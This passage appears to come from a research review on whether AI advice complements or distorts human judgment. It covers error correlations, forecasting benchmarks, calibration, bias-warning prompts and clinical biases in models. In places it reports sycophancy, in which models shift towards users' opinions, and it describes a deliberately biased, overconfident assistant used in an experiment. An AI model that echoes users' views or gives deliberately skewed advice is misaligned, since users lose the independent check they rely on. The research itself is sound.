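| Error covariance γ | Best b | Guaranteed reduction |
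|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| 0 | 0.15 | 0.0225 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| 0.15 or more | none | none |

Even with no overlap, the guaranteed reduction is less than 5% of the original error, because a model with a covariance of only 0.3 predicts the truth only weakly. An overlap of just 0.1 removes most of that reduction.

Because Cov(θ − φ_H, φ_AI) = Cov(θ, φ_AI) − Cov(φ_H, φ_AI), the condition simplifies to Cov(φ_H, φ_AI) < δ. This means the model's estimates must covary more with the truth than with the person's estimates. Measuring the covariance between the two sets of estimates does not require waiting for outcomes. Sycophancy increases this covariance without bringing the model's estimates closer to the truth, so it can remove the guarantee.

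However, a guarantee is a demanding standard. Someone who knew exactly how the model's estimates related to the truth could benefit from almost any model. If its estimates followed their own more closely than the truth, they could give it a negative weight. Someone willing to accept a probable gain could also reasonably use a model that fails the test.

### Overlap in forecasts and survey experiments

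Byun and Wilder compared 7,383 human forecasts on 181 questions from ForecastBench, a forecasting test, with GPT-5's forecasts, and found that human and model errors had a correlation of 0.96. They also compared human and GPT-5-mini forecasts of the results of 43 social science survey experiments, where the correlation between errors was 0.22.

They then tried prompts meant to make the model's advice more complementary. After statistical rescaling, the human forecasts for the survey experiments had a mean squared error of 0.00524. The table shows the results of using a formula to combine these forecasts with the model's.

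| Prompt | Error correlation | Model's own error | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.22 | 0.0285 | 0.00510 |
| Predict the human error and correct for it | 0.18 | 0.0230 | 0.00520 |
| Reason differently from the first answer | 0.21 | 0.0185 | 0.00519 |
| Be contrarian | −0.34 | 0.0351 | 0.00490 |

Only the contrarian prompt made the correlation negative, and it produced the largest reduction, about 6%. It did so by asking for "an unreasonable prediction" in the opposite direction from typical forecasters. Such an answer would mislead a person who took it as advice, though a formula can use it as a clue to what most people would get wrong. With only 43 experiments, the differences between prompts could be due to chance.

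The ForecastBench figures look unreliable. Someone who always answered 50% would have a mean squared error of 0.25, but the human forecasters' error was 0.514 and GPT-5's was 0.451. Asking GPT-5 for an unreasonable forecast reduced its error to 0.216. A mistake in how the data recorded forecasts or outcomes could produce this pattern. The correlation of 0.96 is therefore weak evidence about real forecasters, and the survey experiments, which found modest overlap, are better evidence.

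Measuring the overlap between human and model errors once may not be enough. Byun and Wilder fitted a rule for combining human and model forecasts on some topics and applied it to others. It often worked about as well as a rule fitted on the new topic, but for experiments on immigration attitudes its error was about six times as large.

### Whether different models share one set of biases

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) measured how strongly the errors of different models correlated. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now several generations old, gave probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. The error was the probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The average correlation between pairs of models was 0.77, and 0.78 without the 154 questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. All three models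 overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

Spiro concludes that the models are in effect "a single oracle with noise", and contrasts 0.77 with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical of human forecasters in earlier research. But much of the correlation may come from subtracting the same outcome from both forecasts. Suppose two programs pick probabilities at random between 0% and 100%, and half of the events happen. The programs have nothing in common, yet their errors have a correlation of 0.75:

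ρ = Var(outcome) / [Var(outcome) + Var(forecast)] = 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.083) = 0.75

Good forecasters also share errors they could not have avoided. If two of them rightly give an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, both are wrong by 70 points. A correlation of 0.77 therefore does not show that the models reason alike. A fairer comparison would apply the same calculation to individual people answering the same questions.

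Spiro also compared the pattern of errors across five topics before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The table shows by how many percentage points the models and the Metaculus community overestimated the chance of "yes".

| Topic | Models | Community before ChatGPT | Community after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 7.9 | 0.1 | 1.7 |
| Geopolitics | 7.4 | 6.8 | −6.5 |
| Health | 12.1 | −1.6 | 16.8 |
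| Society | 16.7 | 13.3 | 2.7 |
| Technology | 24.9 | 25.0 | −8.1 |

The models' pattern correlated at 0.87 with the earlier human pattern and at −0.28 with the later one. Spiro infers that the models inherited human biases from their training data. This is plausible, but five data points are too few to establish it. Even the earlier correlation just misses statistical significance (p = 0.053), and it falls to about 0.55 without the technology topic, which has only 16 questions from before ChatGPT. The change between the two periods could easily be chance (p = 0.92). Shared outcomes are also a problem here, because when unusually few events happen in a topic, both people and models look too confident of "yes".

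Finally, Spiro looked for signs that the models' biases had spread to people. For 179 questions open both before and after the launch, Spiro compared the community's forecasts from before November 2022 with those from after the start of February 2023. The community had moved towards the models' forecasts, but it had also moved towards the eventual outcomes. After adjusting for the movement towards outcomes, Spiro estimated that the community had moved about 2.3% of the distance to the models' forecasts (95% confidence interval −2.7% to 7.3%).

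This is weak evidence that nothing had spread, because the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of 2.3%. If a tenth of forecasters had consulted the models and given them the average weight of 0.39, the average forecast would have moved by about 4%, which is well within the interval. The community forecast is a median, so it might have moved even less. The test also used models that did not exist in early 2023, so their forecasts only approximate the advice people could have received then.

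### Asking several models

If k advisers have equally large errors with a correlation of ρ between each pair, averaging their answers reduces error as much as averaging the answers of k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ] independent advisers.

| Error correlation | 3 advisers | 10 advisers | Unlimited advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The three models are equivalent to 1.18 independent ones. Spiro's figure of about 1.3 is the limit for an unlimited number of models. Even so, a rough calculation from Spiro's figures suggests that averaging the three models' forecasts would have given a Brier score of about 0.150, better than the best single model's 0.161 and the three models' average score of 0.175.

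The greater danger is that users treat agreement as confirmation. If three advisers are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, with yes and no equally likely to be correct, their unanimous answers are right 98% of the time when their errors are independent, but only 80% of the time when they always make the same mistakes.

*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) uses an exact formula that avoids the problem of shared outcomes. The squared error of an average forecast equals the forecasters' average squared error minus their average squared distance from the average forecast. If three models forecast 60%, 70% and 80%, the squared error of their average forecast is 0.0067 lower than their average squared error, whether or not the event happens.

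Combining forecasts from newer models often improves accuracy only slightly. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), seven models forecast 104 football matches, and their probabilities had an average correlation of 0.943. The models' individual Brier scores ranged from 0.506 to 0.546, and averaging their probabilities improved on the typical score by only 0.0047. Some of that agreement is harmless, because good forecasters should agree about which team is stronger.

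Aitchison and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a smaller model they had trained for forecasting. On 113 questions, they looked for the best combination of five forecasts, allowing repeated forecasts from the same model. The best combination used two forecasts from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok. Replacing Grok lowered the score by about 1.7 points, on a scale where always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Replacing GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1. Grok alone ranked only third in accuracy, but its forecasts differed more from those of the other models.

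A group of models that disagree can do worse than copies of a single model if that model is much better than the rest. In an experiment in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), groups of three copies of one model gained no more from deliberating than they would have from pooling their separate estimates. But a group of Gemini copies beat a mixed group because Gemini was the most accurate model.

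Multiple-choice questions can also measure overlap in errors, since two models that are both wrong can still choose different answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that pairs from a set of 71 models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both were wrong. If they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers, they would have matched 33% of the time. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies.

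Random choice is a weak baseline, however, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If one of three wrong answers attracts 75% of all mistakes and the other two attract 12.5% each, two independent models would agree 59% of the time when both were wrong. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that measured overlap depends on how the researcher expects independent models to behave, and on which models and questions the study includes. Two models that give the same tempting wrong answer can still mislead someone who asks both, whatever the reason they agree.

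### Comparing newer models with people

Direct comparisons suggest that models resemble one another more than they resemble people. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgments on 3,957 problems, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. Errors had a correlation of 0.60 between a Claude Sonnet model and a Gemini model, but 0.41 between people and a model. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) found a larger gap when people and models tried to spot synthetic images of legal evidence, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.84 between models and 0.26 to 0.34 between people and models. Part of the gap may be noise, because a person's careless mistakes are unlikely to match anyone else's.

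A model's errors can be nearly independent of people's. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026), a pair of specially trained models judged 56 of 89 management research pitches correctly, and a majority of 48 experts judged 37 correctly. If their errors were independent, both would be right on about 23 pitches, and they were both right on 24.

People and models share some everyday mistakes. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 models short scenarios to complete. In one, the soup is on the table and Ali turns on the stove. The correct answer is that the soup gets colder, but people and models often answered that it gets warmer. They tended to get similar scenarios wrong, and people often repeated their errors when they saw the same problem again. But two of the strongest models, DeepSeek-R1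 and GPT-5.2, were right 90% and 87% of the time, compared with 71% for people, and their pattern of answers was less like people's. Such models should be better able to correct people's mistakes than weaker models that share them.

Forecasting errors also partly overlap. *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) compared ten models' forecasts with the prices on a prediction market, where people bet on events and the price reflects their collective forecast. The sizes of the models' errors correlated with the sizes of the market's errors at 0.19 to 0.41, depending on the model. Intellect-3 had the lowest correlation but was also one of the least accurate models, so the independence of its errors was of little use.

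These figures describe people and models that judge separately. Consulting a model can make people's errors more like the model's, which makes the model less useful as a check. Shi and colleagues found that, on problems Sonnet got wrong, groups of three unaided people gave the right majority answer 36.7% of the time. When people first saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet, this fell to 20.6%. Accuracy rose by 7.3 points on the problems Sonnet got right, so overall accuracy hardly changed (62.5% without help and 61.7% with it). With a second method of help, which used Gemini, overall accuracy was slightly higher, but there was a similar fall on the problems Gemini got wrong. The researchers did not design these comparisons to show cause and effect, but the pattern is what we would expect if people adopted the models' errors.

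### When many people consult similar models

A shared adviser can make each person more accurate but the group less accurate. Suppose 100 people estimate a quantity, and their errors have a standard deviation of 20. They all consult the same model and give its estimate a weight of 0.39. The model's error has a standard deviation of 10 and is unrelated to theirs. The table shows the mean squared error, assuming nobody is biased on average.

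| | One person | Average of 100 people, independent errors | Average of 100 people, error correlation 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the model | 400 | 4 | 83 |
| With the model | 164 | 17 | 46 |

When people's errors are independent, using the model makes their average answer worse, because their own errors mostly cancel out but the model's error is the same for everyone and does not. When people already share some errors, the model improves the average as well. This benefit would shrink or disappear if the model made the same errors.

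Whether models make independent mistakes also matters when nobody averages their judgments. Kim and colleagues simulated employers who used models to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 employers, each using a model chosen at random, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the employers had ranked applicants randomly and independently, the figure would have been 0.3%. Accurate employers would also reject many of the same unsuitable people, so not all of these rejections are mistakes. But when models share errors, an applicant whom one model underrates is less likely to find an employer that judges them differently.

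The loss of variety may extend to what people write and think about. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) cites several studies in which models made their users' output more alike, and identifies post-training as the most consistent cause of models' own narrow output. *The One-Word Census* (2026) finds that 105 models converged on the same one-word answers, and traces most of this convergence to instruction tuning.

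Models do not agree on everything. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) compared the values implied by models' and physicians' clinical decisions, and found no evidence that these values varied less among models than among physicians. But a patient usually encounters only the model their clinic has chosen. Variety among models protects people only if different people use different models, or if someone compares the models' answers.

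## Model assistance in forecasting

Forecasting is a good test of whether a model improves human judgment, because nobody knows the right answer when the forecast is due and it can be checked later. Unlike the Linda problem, which a model may have memorised, next month's election result can't be in its training data. Researchers lose this advantage when they test models on past events. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model may then know the outcomes from its training, or its data may include information from after the supposed date of the forecast.

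The Brier score suits forecasting because it rewards people for stating what they believe. Someone who believes an event has probability p but states q can expect a score of:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The last term is zero only when q equals p. Lower scores are better, so a forecaster who believes 70% but reports 90% worsens their expected score from 0.21 to 0.25.

Researchers can also measure particular biases if they have enough forecasts. If a forecaster gives each of 50 events a 90% chance and only 40 of them (80%) happen, the forecaster is overconfident by 10 percentage points. A forecaster shows base-rate neglect when, without good reason, their forecasts for a kind of event stay far from how often such events occur.

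Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, give a consequential example. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US intelligence agencies stated with high confidence that the country had weapons of mass destruction. Only about 13% of all countries, and about 17% of Middle Eastern countries, had such weapons. A much higher estimate for Iraq was defensible because it had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, but the agencies never discussed a base rate in their assessments.

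### What an hour of training does for people

The human standard comes from the randomised training experiment described earlier. The Good Judgment Project, one of five university teams in the US intelligence tournament, ran the experiment with volunteers. Mellers and colleagues reported on the first two years in 2014, and Chang and colleagues analysed all four years.

The training took at most an hour. It taught people to base their first estimate on the base rate of a comparison class, a group of similar past events. It also covered averaging independent estimates, using statistical models, updating on new evidence and watching for common biases. Later versions added lessons on political institutions and on which questions deserve the most effort. In the first year, another group received scenario training instead, which taught them to question their assumptions and consider the best and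 worst cases.

| Tournament | Untrained Brier score | Trained Brier score | Reported improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12, probability training | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 2011–12, scenario training | 0.42 | 0.38 | 11% |
| 2012–13 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 2013–14 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 2014–15 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

These scores use an older version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2. For yes-or-no questions, the gains are equivalent to about 0.01 to 0.025 on the usual scale of 0 to 1. The analysis includes only people who answered more than 30 questions in a year, so it measures the effect of training on committed forecasters.

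It is unclear which lessons helped. In the final year, trained forecasters recorded the principles behind their forecasts, and those who cited comparison classes tended to be more accurate. But the forecasters chose when to cite one, and questions with an obvious comparison class may be easier. Scenario training, whose main lessons did not include base rates, worked as well as probability training.

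Some of the benefit may have come from updating more often. In the third year, trained people averaged 4.27 forecasts per question, compared with 1.90 for untrained people. Extra updating accounted for a significant part of the gain in two of the four years, according to the statistical analysis. Training did not seem to make people work longer, since both groups reported similar hours in the last year.

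These forecasters had little overconfidence to remove. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* reports overconfidence of 3%, and 1% for trained forecasters who worked in teams. This fits the earlier finding that the training helped mainly by reducing noise. The project put its top 2% of forecasters in a group it called superforecasters. According to *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), the best forecasters were more open-minded and knew more about geopolitics than others, and they treated forecasting as a skill that needs practice.

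### Forecasting with a biased assistant

A model could give an untrained person the same lessons during the forecast. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) tested this in November 2023 by randomly assigning people recruited online to one of three assistants. After exclusions, 991 people remained.

Two of the assistants used GPT-4 Turbo. The good assistant had instructions to act as a superforecaster, start from base rates and give ranges of uncertainty. The biased assistant had instructions to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The control group had an older and much weaker model, DaVinci-003, with instructions not to forecast. None of the assistants could search the internet. Every participant had to send at least one message but could otherwise choose how much to use the assistant.

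People forecast six numbers for the end of December. The table shows each assistant's error when the researchers asked it directly, and the average error of the people who used it. The researchers divided people's errors on each question by the standard deviation of the control group's errors, to make errors comparable across questions.

| Question | Good assistant alone | Biased assistant alone | People with control model | People with good assistant | People with biased assistant |
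|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US transport share index | −6% | +13% | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Migrants reaching Europe by sea | +20% | +471% | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Bitcoin hash rate | −49% | +57% | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 |
| Commercial flights in operation | −4% | +46% | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| AI papers on a preprint site | −55% | +322% | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Roubles per US dollar | −15% | +70% | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
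| Average | | | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |

People with the good assistant had 24% less error than the control group, and people with the biased assistant had 28% less. The difference between those two groups could easily be due to chance. The biased assistant's own forecasts were worse on all six questions, but its users did better than the good assistant's users on three of them.

One question strongly influenced this result. It asked about the hash rate, which measures the computing power of the bitcoin network, and many people seem to have confused it with the price of a bitcoin. The median answer was about 100,000 times higher among people with the biased assistant, which happened to put them closer to the truth. Without this question, error fell by 41% with the good assistant and 29% with the biased one, and the difference was statistically significant. This comparison seems more informative,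 but the researchers chose it after seeing the data. They also departed from their plan by trimming extreme errors in all three groups instead of only in the control group, so the exact gains depend on how one treats extreme answers.

The experiment has no group that forecast without a model. Schoenegger and colleagues acknowledge that the assistants could have made people's forecasts worse than they would have been alone, though they think this unlikely.

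More importantly, the experiment measured accuracy rather than bias. People gave a single number for each question, with no probability or range, so their answers cannot show whether they became overconfident. A direct test would be to ask people for ranges they are 90% sure contain the answer and count how many do. The results might show that the biased assistant made people both more accurate and more overconfident.

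### Why the biased assistant may have helped

The simplest explanation is that the model gives people information they lack. Few people know how many commercial flights operate on a given day, and even an estimate that is 46% too high shows them roughly how large the number is. Suppose the true value is 100, someone guesses 1,000 and the model's estimate is 146. If the person gives that estimate a weight of 0.39, the average from earlier research on advice, their answer falls to about 667 and their error falls by 37%.

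The assistant may also have helped by teaching people a better way to approach the questions, but the experiment limits how much this can explain. Without the hash-rate question, the good assistant reduced error by 0.27 and the biased one by 0.19. An assistant instructed to use bad methods therefore produced about 70% of the gain, and the rest may reflect the good assistant's better numbers as much as its better methods.

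Third, discussing a question with any capable assistant may make people think harder, and Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that this was a main factor. They gave the control group a model partly so that everyone would engage with the task, but people have little reason to keep talking to a weak model that gives no forecasts. Because the control model differed from the others in both ability and whether it gave numbers, the design cannot separate the effect of effort from the effect of information.

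Averaging may also have cancelled some of the scatter. The researchers could not test this because they collected only people's final estimates, not their first ones.

The paper's test of group accuracy uses medians, which wild answers barely affect. Without the hash-rate question, the error on this measure was 0.15 in the control group, 0.11 with the good assistant and 0.28 with the biased one. The biased assistant therefore seems to have helped people who would otherwise have been wildly wrong, while making more typical answers worse. This pattern fits the information explanation best, and it suggests that a biased model is a poor adviser for anyone who already knows the rough answer.

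### How good model forecasters are now

GPT-4 Turbo was a weak forecaster by current standards. Metaculus regularly compares professional forecasters with bots, which are programs that use language models to forecast. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a difference far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 points in spring 2026.

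The best individual people still have a small advantage over bots. In the summer, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

In the Metaculus Cup, people and AI systems compete directly on about 50 questions. People finished first and second in the spring, and a system from the company Preseen finished third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that by 20 August, a bot led the summer competition and AI systems held five of the top ten places. AI systems eventually took the top two places, and AFP reported in October that no AI had won the cup before. Luck matters a lot with so few questions, but the results agree with the team comparison.

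These winners are specialised systems, and someone who asks a chatbot for a forecast may get a weaker one. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a simpler bot, which combined Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a news search, ranked 33rd against 1,130 people in the spring cup, but also 33rd among the 54 who had answered most of the questions. An older model with a simple set-up therefore did better than most casual forecasters but worse than most committed ones.

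There is more dispute about ForecastBench, the test mentioned in the last section. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a statistical tie. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving models with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness.

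Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters see the market price. *The copier line* calculates that 442 of 527 entries scored worse than that price and that none demonstrably beat it. A model can therefore score well on these questions by copying a human crowd, and a high score is little evidence that it could correct that crowd's biases. The Metaculus comparisons are better evidence that models now forecast about as well as skilled people.

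### How forecasting systems correct their own errors

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), a report from a research group at the investment firm Bridgewater, describes a system that corrects its forecasts in several steps. First, several copies of a model each search for news about the question, basing each new search on what they have already found. Each copy then gives a probability.

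These forecasts vary widely between runs. A run may miss an important article or rely too heavily on the wrong base rate, and averaging many runs cancels much of this noise. When the researchers asked a model to read all the forecasts and choose a final answer, it did worse than the simple average because it gave outliers too much weight. The model was more useful as a supervisor that looked for disagreements between the runs and searched for facts to settle them.

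Averaging doesn't remove an error that every run shares. Alur and colleagues found that models hedge, giving perhaps 60% to an event whose true probability is 85%. They suspect that training on human ratings causes this. Their correction is Platt scaling, which replaces the model's probability p with p′:

log[p′ / (1 − p′)] = a · log[p / (1 − p)] + b

Developers choose a and b by comparing earlier forecasts with their outcomes. If a is above 1 and b is 0, a forecast of 50% stays the same and other forecasts move away from 50%. With a = 2, for example, 60% becomes 69%, 85% becomes 97% and 20% becomes 6%.

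This correction works only while the model keeps making the same mistake. If events it forecasts at 60% happen 60% of the time, changing the forecast to 69% makes the expected Brier score about 0.009 worse. A developer who moves to a new model therefore has to check the correction again. Platt scaling also adds no information, so it can't distinguish the more likely of two events that both have a 60% forecast.

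Hedging is the opposite of overconfidence, which forecasters usually worry about in people. By the formula for advice, a hedging model could therefore partly cancel an overconfident user's error, but it would make an already cautious user more cautious.

Models can also review one another's forecasts. Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, had groups of three models forecast 202 questions, read each other's reasoning and forecast again. When the groups contained three different models with the same background information, error fell by about 4%, measured by log loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. Groups of three copies of one model did not improve, probably because copies tend to share their mistakes. The 4% gain is weak evidence because it was the only significant result among four tests (p = 0.017) and the researchers did not adjust for multiple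 tests.

Adding more forecasters helps only if they are good enough. In the Metaculus comparison, a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points, far more than the team of the ten best bots did.

### Prompts that warn against bias

Adding a sentence to a prompt is easier for ordinary users than running dozens of searches or recalibrating a model. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 such additions with a plain request for a probability. It tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 on 100 yes-or-no questions. The table shows how some of the additions changed the average Brier score. Negative numbers mean better forecasts.

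| Addition to the prompt | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Think in frequencies across similar cases | −0.014 |
| Start from the base rate | −0.011 |
| Imagine success and failure (premortem) | −0.008 |
| Beware of overconfidence | 0.000 |
| Beware of anchoring | +0.001 |
| Beware of round numbers | +0.011 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 |
| Propose several forecasts, evaluate them and select one | +0.033 |

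In the main analysis, no addition made forecasts significantly better, and the last two made them significantly worse. A simpler analysis found small benefits from thinking about frequencies and starting from base rates, but it did not account for many of the forecasts being about the same questions. In a second study, the researchers combined the most promising additions, tried prompts from other sources and included two reasoning models. Again, nothing reliably helped, and a prompt written by superforecasters made the models' forecasts worse.

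The test could have missed small benefits. An improvement had to be at least about 0.011 to stand out from chance, even before adjusting for the number of prompts, and the hour of human training improved forecasts by only about 0.01 to 0.025 on the same scale. Starting from the base rate may therefore help models about as much as the weaker versions of the training helped people, and it takes little effort to try.

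The warning about overconfidence probably failed because these models' forecasts weren't very confident. With the plain prompt, the forecasts were on average only 13 percentage points from 50%. Asking for Bayesian reasoning increased this distance to 20 points and made the forecasts less accurate.

That seems to conflict with the finding that pushing forecasts away from 50% improves them. The difference may arise because the models in the prompt test could not search for information. Many of the questions were about things like whether the temperature at a French weather station would be higher a week later. Staying near 50% is sensible for a forecaster with no relevant information, but it is a bias in a system that has found good evidence and doesn't fully use it.

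### How much weight people give a model's forecast

Even an excellent forecast helps only people who receive it and use it. In Liu and Sinchaisri's experiment, people gave about a third of the weight to their own first estimate and about two-thirds to their two AI advisers combined. This combined weight is well above the average of 0.39 for advice in general, but the weight on a single model's forecast may be lower.

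In some rounds, people had to take an extra step to get the advice. Some never tried, and others tried but failed. As with debiasing methods, a fair measure of the average effect has to include these people.

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) cites two experiments from 2026 on business decisions. In one, by Kanis and colleagues, using a language model changed how broadly and deeply people thought about a problem but did not necessarily improve their predictions, especially under time pressure. In the other, by Camuffo and colleagues, the system's design determined whether users examined its output critically or delegated the decision to it.

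### When to adjust a model's forecast

If a model forecasts better than its user, the user's adjustments can easily make its forecast worse. Suppose neither is biased on average, the model's errors have a standard deviation of σ_m, the person's have a standard deviation of σ_p, and the correlation between them is ρ. The weight on the person's own estimate that minimises the squared error is:

h = (σ_m² − ρσ_mσ_p) / (σ_m² + σ_p² − 2ρσ_mσ_p)

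This is above zero only if ρ is less than σ_m / σ_p. In the table, the person's typical error is 20 and the model's is 10, so the model alone has a mean squared error of 100.

| Error correlation | Best weight on the person | Error with the best weight | Error with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 80 | 125 |
| 0.2 | 0.14 | 91 | 145 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 100 | 175 |

Even when the person's errors are unrelated to the model's, giving the model's forecast the usual weight of 0.39 is worse than copying it. In the last section's example, that weight reduces the person's error from 400 to 164, but copying the model would reduce it to 100. Researchers who compare only aided and unaided people would call this a success and miss the better option.

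Csaszar and colleagues found a similar pattern in a real forecasting task. They asked models, 346 managers and three trained investors which of 30 technology projects still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter would raise the most. The best model's ranking correlated at 0.74 with the actual result, while the people's rankings correlated at 0.04 to 0.45. Combined human and model rankings were no more accurate than the best model's. The comparison somewhat favours the model, because the researchers identified the best model after seeing the results, while a manager has to choose one beforehand.

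People have more to add when they forecast about as well as the model. Alur and colleagues tested their system on 1,610 questions from prediction markets, where it did slightly worse than the market price. Combining the two did better than the price alone, so the system must have used information that the price didn't reflect, or weighted the evidence differently. The near tie on Metaculus suggests that professional forecasters and the best bots could also gain from combining their forecasts, as long as they make different errors.

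Evidence from companies suggests that the value of human adjustments to forecasts depends on the situation. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes a large field experiment in retail in which automated forecasts did best when demand was highly uncertain and the forecast period was short. Uncertainty may tempt managers to intervene even when they have nothing to add. The paper also describes a study of sales forecasts in which human judgment remained essential for rare or unexpected events. For example, a manager who knows that the road outside a shop will close next week has good reason to change a forecast based on past sales.

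A user with such information could also give it to the model and ask for a new forecast. The model can then weigh the new fact against everything else, so the user does not have to guess how much to adjust the forecast. It is probably best for the user to leave out their own estimate, since models tend to move towards their users' opinions. This suggestion is based on research on sycophancy, and the forecasting studies did not test it.

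A model can also adjust a human forecast. To correct human errors, Byun and Wilder prompt the model to adjust by double the error it estimates. If people say 60% and the model estimates 50%, it should answer 40%, so that the two forecasts average 50%. If the model's estimate is right, a user who adopts its answer without knowing about the doubling would be as wrong as before, in the opposite direction.

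Forecasters can find out whether their adjustments to a model's forecasts help by recording both versions for every question and comparing the Brier scores once the outcomes are known. If the adjusted forecasts are consistently worse over many questions, forecasters should make smaller adjustments or adjust only when they have a specific fact that the model lacks.

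## Model assistance in medicine, courts, hiring and research review

Forecasters can check their adjustments against what happened, but many other professionals seldom can. A judge may never learn whether an acquitted defendant was guilty, and a funder cannot see what a rejected project would have found. Someone who takes on a model's bias in such work could keep it for years without noticing. Organisations therefore tend to require a qualified person to approve whatever the model produces, as a safeguard.

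### Biases in models' clinical advice

In *Cognitive Biases and Artificial Intelligence*, Wang and Redelmeier (2024) gave GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro ten short medical cases. Each case targeted one bias and came in two versions. The researchers told the models to answer as 500 invented clinicians who differed in specialty, experience, gender and location. The table shows four of GPT-4's results.

| Bias | Difference between the versions | GPT-4's answers |
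|---|---|---|
| Framing | Results of lung surgery given as survival or death rates | 75% or 12% recommended surgery |
| Primacy (overweighting what comes first) | Case opens with coughing up blood or with chronic lung disease | 100% or 26% listed a blood clot in the lung |
| Hindsight | Patient died or recovered after the same treatment | 85% or 0% called the treatment inappropriate |
| Base-rate neglect | Disease common or rare | 94% or 93% allowed correctly for false positives |

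GPT-4 was biased in nine of the ten cases. Its framing gap was 63 points, compared with the 34 points that earlier research found in physicians (Petrova, 2025, *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning*). The exception was base-rate neglect, a belief task with a calculable answer. This fits the earlier finding that large models handle such tasks better than preferences. Gemini showed no framing effect in the surgery case, and in some other cases it leaned the opposite way from people.

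The 500 simulated clinicians were one model answering 500 times, and there was only one case for each bias, so the gaps are weak evidence of how GPT-4 would do on other cases. Both models are also several generations old.

Warning a model about cognitive biases made little difference in *Forewarning Artificial Intelligence about Cognitive Biases* (2025). Wang and Redelmeier asked a GPT model to keep such biases in mind. Its replies became 50% longer and discussed the biases more than 100 times as often, but overall bias fell by only 6.9%. Like Pip with its advice about decoys, the model still showed biases that it could describe.

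Reasoning models did better on some of these biases. *Artificial intelligence chain-of-thought reasoning in nuanced medical scenarios* compared models from DeepSeek, OpenAI and Google with 2,507 physicians on ten scenarios. One model reduced six of the ten biases, but its recommendations were inflexible. The researchers measured this with entropy, which is zero when all answers are the same and, for a yes-or-no choice, one bit when they split evenly. A model that always recommends surgery has no framing gap, but a doctor can't tell from its answers that the decision is close. Hindsight bias and the decoy effect persisted in all the models.

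Another test adds a misleading cue to medical exam questions and measures how far accuracy falls. *HALF* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model, answered 92.5% of the ordinary questions correctly and lost an average of 1.9 points to the cues. DeepSeek V3 lost 25 points to cues about frequency and 20 to cues about consensus. The extra reasoning may not explain o4-mini's advantage, since *LLM Reasoning Does Not Protect Against Clinical Cognitive Biases* found no protection when it compared two open models with their reasoning versions on the same set of questions. Some of the lost accuracy may not be bias, because a good adviser should take it into account when a doctor truthfully reports that a disease is common locally or that colleagues agree on a diagnosis.

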